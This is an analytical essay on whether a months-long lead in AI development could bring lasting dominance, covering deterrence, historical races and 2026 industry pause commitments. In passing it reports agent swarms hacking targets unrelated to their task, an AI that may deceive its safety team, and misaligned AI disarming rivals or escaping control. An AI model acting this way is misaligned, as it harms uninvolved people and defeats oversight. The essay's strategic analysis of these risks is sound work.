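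Kokotajlo replies in the LessWrong discussion that engineers who take apart a new product to copy it work at human speed, so if the leader is advancing 100 times faster than normal, the copy will be obsolete before they finish it. Davidson answers that the engineers would have AI as well, perhaps a Chinese model six months behind or an American one that they rent. Kokotajlo expects a model six months behind to be uncompetitive, and Davidson accepts that it might be too slow to keep up. They then disagree about whether anyone would sell the followers better AI, and how long the industrial boom would last after AI progress levelled off.

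Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about whether a leader could do without companies such as ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If the lead is six months, ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait for the follower's AI, which would leave the leader with little bargaining power. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could steal ASML's data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expects the most valuable knowledge to be offline or in people's heads, and thinks replacing the factories would take many months.

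### Whether one company could do it

A company starts from a much smaller base than a country. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of robots, factories and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. It must overtake the rest before another developer has equally good AI, which takes between eight and nine doublings if the rest of the world's capital stays the same:

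| Time until a rival has equally good AI | How often the company's capital must double |
|---|---|
| 1 month | Every 3.5 days |
| 3 months | Every 11 days |
| 6 months | Every 3 weeks |
| 9 months | Every month |
| 2 years | Every 12 weeks |

Davidson expects such capital to take about a year to double just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson later decided that the nine months should start at the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far better at designing robots. This makes the idea more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it.

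Kokotajlo is more open to very fast construction. He gives a 5 to 50 percent chance that superintelligent AI could design and build nanobots (microscopic robots) in under three months. The comparison by dollar value may also be too strict, since a smaller stock of better robots could add more to future growth than a larger stock of old machinery.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long doubted that a small project could dominate. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano points out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He also thinks governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would to seize everyone else's.

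Christiano does find it plausible that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replies in the review that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control through lobbying and political manoeuvres planned by AI. Christiano's objection is stronger against a company that competes openly than against one that wins over a powerful state.

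A country that outgrew the others might still lose its lead, because technology would eventually reach its limits and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. Whether the first country to arrive could exclude the others is an open question.

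### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

A technological lead might produce a military advantage faster than an industrial one. Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to fortify, yet a coalition of roughly equal size with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a ground war of about 100 hours.

If AI made military technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, a lead of two and a half to three and a half months would be worth 20 to 30 years of progress at the usual speed. If it advanced only ten times as fast, the same advantage would take a lead of two to three years. These figures hold only if the leading country can design, build and field new weapons at the accelerated pace.

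But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence limits what any economic or technological lead can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia's leaders consider vital.

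This limit depends on a country's second-strike capability, which means that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. To remove the limit, a leader in the AI race would have to destroy all those weapons at once, disable the networks that order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation ineffective.

Submarines make the first option very hard. The ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or deploy decoys that sound like submarines. If a country had an independent 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, it would sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time, and one survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Rodriguez, who conducted the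 interview, reports that the guests think even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

The president would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. The problem is worse in the usual race scenario, because that AI may be the one the safety team suspects of deceiving people.

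Lalwani accepts that a very fast intelligence explosion could change this assessment, since the other side might have no time to develop countermeasures. Pimpale (2026) also warns, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Davidson expects that a country with nearly all the world's output would eventually overcome them. The longer that takes, however, the less likely it is that a lead of months will be enough.

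### What earlier leads achieved

The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years and didn't give the United States command of the world. Bostrom lists it among six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, with approximate gaps:

| Technology | First | Gap to the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months |
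| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

None of these leads gave either country lasting control over the other. Secret leads in software haven't obviously given anyone lasting control either. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered them, but Britain gained no lasting dominance from this.

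Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in the late 1940s and chosen not to use it. Prominent thinkers, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Instead, in 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Stalin, whose side could easily be outvoted at the United Nations, refused.

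Participants in the 2014 reading group disagreed about whether force would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The US nuclear monopoly may therefore have been too weak to give control, or the consequences of using it may have been too severe.

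Bostrom argues that AI could remove the second obstacle. A country far enough ahead might disarm its rivals without killing anyone, which would be much more tempting than a nuclear war. A misaligned AI with such an advantage might also lack the caution that restrains governments, and if it were a single agent, it wouldn't face a split among its supporters. So American restraint in the 1940s is better evidence about what a government would do with a lead than about what its AI would do.

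The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru point the other way, because in each case a few hundred men brought down an empire. Disease and many local allies helped them, but Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but the Spanish advantage in steel, ships and guns was far more than a few months' progress.

Another historical objection is that no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, even though progress was accelerating and Britain had a large lead. Kokotajlo answers that spies and competitors had decades to learn from an entire economy, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas to itself for the few months or years that mattered. This difference depends on the company protecting its models, and in *AI 2027* China steals one of OpenBrain's.

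### Doubts about a finish line

Jeffrey Ding's history of general-purpose technologies, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, gives a broader reason to doubt that being first is enough. Using a technology widely usually brings greater returns than making it slightly better, according to the summary of Ding's book in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026). A factory or hospital can gain a great deal from a model that is nearly as good as the best.

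On this view, the follower may be better placed than the leader. Klaassen and McDonald write that China has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million and uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a future with no winner, in which the United States leads in the best models and in compute while China leads in spreading cheaper AI around the world and putting it into machines and factories.

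The same arithmetic applies to factories as to models. If a country's stock of robots doubles every year, a six-month head start multiplies it by only 1.4, and a follower that began with twice as many robots would still have more. If the stock doubles every month, the same head start multiplies it by 64, and the follower's larger initial stock hardly matters.

Armed forces can also lose a lead by adopting models slowly. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a model 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are six months ahead but take 20 months to reach the armed forces, while Chinese models take ten. Chinese forces would then have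 equivalent AI four months before American ones.

Graylin argues that there is no finish line because competitors can copy each advance and the best model is so often overtaken. This is good evidence about the market for AI, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. An AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, without first persuading customers, retraining a workforce or rebuilding factories. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this already matters.

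The case that AI is different is therefore fairly strong for how a capability gap grows, but much weaker for lasting power, which still depends on armies, factories and governments. Superintelligent AI might speed up all three, but progress in software doesn't show that it would do so within months.

### What happens if the rival attacks

A country that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first may try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to dominance, using anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

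AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea that a narrow lead can decide the outcome. It argues that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that gave it overwhelming military power, so its rivals would have a strong reason to threaten sabotage first.

If the threat works, a longer lead may be worth less than a shorter one. Suppose a country is six months ahead, and continuing at full speed would provoke an attack that set it back nine months. It would end up three months behind. It would do better to slow down enough to avoid the attack, even if its lead shrank to one month.

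If deterrence worked, the threat of sabotage would reduce what a country loses by pausing as well as what it gains by racing. A rival that overtook a paused leader couldn't continue toward dominance without risking sabotage too.

The main objection is that countries might not know when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the strategy lacks clear limits on AI development that each side could monitor, and that its threats might not be credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than the strategy's proponents admit. Graylin's report that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025 supports this. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it or be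 able to retaliate, and that an attack might not achieve much.

Deterrence is least reliable in a fast intelligence explosion, which is also when a lead of months matters most. In Bostrom's example, the rival would have three months after the leader reached the crossover to notice, decide and attack. A country that knows it may get little warning could attack early, on poor evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

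The leader could also sabotage its rivals. Kokotajlo expects the first group with superintelligence to ask whether it can slow its rivals before they catch up, and to find a fairly effective way. Davidson considers this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. The main problem with a short lead is that it runs out, and a leader would solve that problem if it used a six-month lead to hold everyone else back for five years.

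### When months would decide

A lead of months is most likely to be decisive under the conditions in the middle column:

| | Months probably decide | Months probably don't decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | The fastest phase is shorter than the lead | Progress stays gradual or soon levels off |
| Source of progress | The leader's own secret research | Research that others can copy or buy |
| Use of the advantage | New weapons, robots or political influence within weeks | Years of building, testing and adoption |
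| Nuclear deterrence | The leader can neutralise all the rival's weapons | Enough weapons survive to retaliate |
| Rival's response | The rival notices too late or can't do much | The rival can stop or delay the leader |

The leader doesn't need every condition in the middle column. For example, it might gain control of a government without defeating anyone's nuclear forces. But fast progress alone isn't enough, because the leader must also use its advantage to achieve something lasting before the advantage disappears.

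These conditions are related, so multiplying separate probabilities for them would make a decisive lead look too unlikely. Very fast AI progress would also bring new weapons sooner, make copying harder and slow a rival's response. Gradual progress would leave time for followers to copy, armies to adapt and governments to intervene.

Even when a lead of months decides the outcome, the leader may not need all of it. In Bostrom's example, a leader more than three months ahead finishes the fast phase before its rival begins it. A country four to eight months ahead could therefore halt capability research for up to one to five months before the crossover and still finish before its rival begins, if the rival's pace did not change. A company only one month ahead would still be in the fast phase when its rival began, even without a pause.

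## What leading developers have promised and done

The record so far doesn't show developers holding back when they are far ahead and refusing to when a rival is close, as would be expected if only a developer with a lead can stop. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed, not even OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, a model Chinese developers took 14 months to match. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run although it was at best about a month ahead of its nearest American competitor.

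The increase in danger over that time probably explains more than the size of the lead does. A developer with a long lead and a harmless model has time to stop but no reason to. No developer has had both a long lead and a model that frightened it, so nobody knows whether one in that position would stop.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The oldest promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter and applies if OpenAI is behind. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The charter gives an example of a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This is close to what Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation. But OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor is careful enough and close enough to qualify.

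Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safety measures in place in time. It made an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

By 2025 Anthropic's policy contained a broader exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

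OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its use of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

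These clauses rest on a different argument from the one about losing a race. A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor is already dangerous only needs to believe that its own extra risk is small. It can believe this without thinking that the competitor's victory would be a disaster or that being first matters. The weakness is that every company can reason this way, and if each adds a little risk because the others are already careless, the total may be large.

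In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

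Anthropic's leaders decide for themselves whether both conditions are met, though a company can seldom be sure that it leads. A cautious chief executive could treat the clause as a reason to stop, but one who did not want to stop could nearly always say that the lead was too uncertain.

### The months before the September call

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which could use its hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The company gave up sales but could still use the model in its own research, so the decision is little evidence of whether a developer will let a rival catch up technically.

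The US government forced a bigger interruption in June. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, then restricted access to OpenAI's. Twenty days is about two-thirds of the usual lead between American companies. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) found Anthropic winning the competition in mid-September. Losing three weeks of sales had evidently not put the company out of the race, though the restrictions on OpenAI may have helped.

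In July employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories called for a way to slow everyone down, which puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

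OpenAI's Pachocki went further in early September, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Two days after Sloan's post, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

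### A call to slow down, and its backers

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were the speed-up in AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also pointed to milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

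Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that others can verify what it does. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second may conflict with the law, and he says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

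The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace the same day, within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the companies their chips, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

The endorsements required little of those who made them. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, and nobody had to slow down until the others did. Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Anthropic built stronger models that autumn, which supports the warning.

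Public statements may still have some effect. In the model where firms can pace together, a leader slows down if it expects its rival to do the same. Four chief executives who say they want to slow down give one another some reason to expect that, though their companies' later behaviour would be better evidence.

### What the White House Accord changes

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

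None of these commitments makes a competitor slow down, so a company deciding whether to halt its research would face the same risk of losing first place as before. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord could make a later agreement easier to check. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If auditors can see unreleased models and training runs, a company that slows down is more likely to find out whether its competitors have too. But an auditor who reports only to a company's own board may make that company safer without letting competitors know whether it has slowed down. The accord doesn't cover Chinese developers.

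If the law required audits, every American company would bear their cost, so none could gain by skipping them. But a law that required only audits and board oversight wouldn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

### Anthropic holds back

Anthropic announced its first real restrictions on its own development on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. They came weeks after the company said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Together with the events of April and June, they make up a short list:

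| Date in 2026 | What stopped or waited | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Mythos Preview | No fixed term | Anthropic |
| June | Sale of Anthropic's best models | 20 days | US government |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Anthropic |
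| November | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Anthropic |

None of the developers listed here halted all capability research. Anthropic also moved staff, which may matter as much as the delays. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leads. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It would postpone pretraining again if it wasn't satisfied by January.

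*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where, he says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Anthropic paused only pretraining, and Lifland estimates a delay of two or three days, less than a tenth of the usual lead between American companies.

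The 14-day wait is a harder test, because it could eventually erase Anthropic's whole lead and its competitors haven't promised to wait too. But Anthropic has accepted the rule only as an experiment and can drop it before the delays add up.

Anthropic's wait is also only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace. Amodei says the wait may grow and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The difference is consistent with a company accepting more delay when its competitors must accept it too. It doesn't precisely measure the effect of competition, because Anthropic may also want to learn how the wait works before extending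 it.

The delay resembles, in one respect, the promise that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. The company decided that its next model needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide, and it put off training until it could. Anthropic had dropped the promise because competitors wouldn't stop. They hadn't stopped, but it held back anyway, for a limited time and on its own terms. This suggests that a binding promise to pause is harder for a company to accept than a particular pause.

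Anthropic may have had self-interested reasons for the delay. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement and had since dipped below the offer price of $83, so the company had reason to reassure investors and regulators. Better security and filters might also protect it from another forced withdrawal like the one in June. On the other hand, holding back new models loses sales, which a newly listed company would be reluctant to do. Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay.

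It is also impossible to observe what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Training runs start late for ordinary reasons, such as delayed chips or a method that needs more work, and only people inside the company could say whether this one would have started on time. Evaluators with employee-like access could check that in future, but not how competitors would have behaved if Anthropic had gone ahead.

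### Why Amodei stops short of a pause

Earlier in 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown of AI development untenable. If companies in democratic countries stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By September he was arguing for a slowdown, but he still objected to a pause. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To that end, he supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

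*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but warned against the United States delaying alone. His objection to a pause is therefore partly about whether anyone can verify it.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would reverse the order. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. They also doubt that a domestic slowdown can make the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes, because they think reducing it that far would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

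The disagreement is partly about whether China would see an American pause as an invitation or as a chance to catch up. By Gan's version of the pause budget, a three-month halt would reduce a six-month lead to three and a half months. That would be a serious loss if the talks failed, but the US could resume while still ahead. Resuming might be politically difficult, though, because the government would be restarting research it had just called too dangerous to continue.

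Bauschard also objects to Amodei's reasoning about China. Amodei warns in the same essay that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Amodei also has a reason for staying ahead that doesn't involve China. Anthropic's strategy is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. A leading company has more of this influence, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

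Amodei says the "race to the top" strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company that fell from first place to second would lose only some of its influence over competitors. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still far too low.

### The charge of regulatory capture

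David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded to the September essay within a day. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), his message was that the two companies should slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that they don't need Washington's permission to do so. Sacks wants liability for harmful products, rather than government approval, to keep the companies careful. He later called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to protect themselves from competition.

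Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down by itself, and Anthropic's November measures show that a company can do so. But the companies' main complaint is that their competitors would carry on, and being free to slow down individually doesn't help with that. If an agreement between them to develop more slowly might break competition law, as Amodei suggests, they do need the government's involvement to make one.

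The suspicion about motives is reasonable. A rich company can afford licensed testing and permanent evaluators more easily than a new one can, and Karpf, who is no ally of Sacks, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it called for rules. But other parts of the plan don't fit the suspicion well. A 60-day wait on models with significantly greater capabilities would restrict the leading companies most. A company seeking protection would normally want one federal law to replace stricter state laws, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also says that a company that complies should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

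Liability works by making companies fear the cost of a lawsuit after an accident. If a misaligned AI took control, there might be no court left to hear the case, so liability alone would not deter a company that expected this.

### Politicians and players

American officials have been less consistent about pausing than Bessent's short answer suggests. Bessent treated China's response as settled, but Vice President JD Vance had earlier treated it as an open question. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read *AI 2027*, replied that he didn't know. He wondered whether Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China didn't.

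In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He then signed a version that relied on voluntary cooperation. Yet in the same month as Fortune's report, his government took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. The administration may still interrupt a company when something alarms it, despite its stated concern about keeping the lead, at least if research can continue.

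Race scenarios can be played out more often in the AI Futures Project's war games than in real life. Kokotajlo reports that the games often lead to shutdown agreements, though usually late ones. This is some evidence against the assumption that two governments in a close race could never agree to stop.

It is weak evidence about how often they would. Kokotajlo gave a general impression and did not report how many agreements players made or how large the leads were at the time. The players can negotiate in one room and have no investors or voters to answer to. They also choose to attend an exercise run by people who expect AI to become dangerous quickly, so they may be more willing than real officials to believe a warning.

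The more useful result is probably that the agreements came late, because real officials have even more reasons to wait for unmistakable evidence. The Hugging Face attack was an early warning that did little economic damage. Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown, and Anthropic's restrictions came 11 weeks later.
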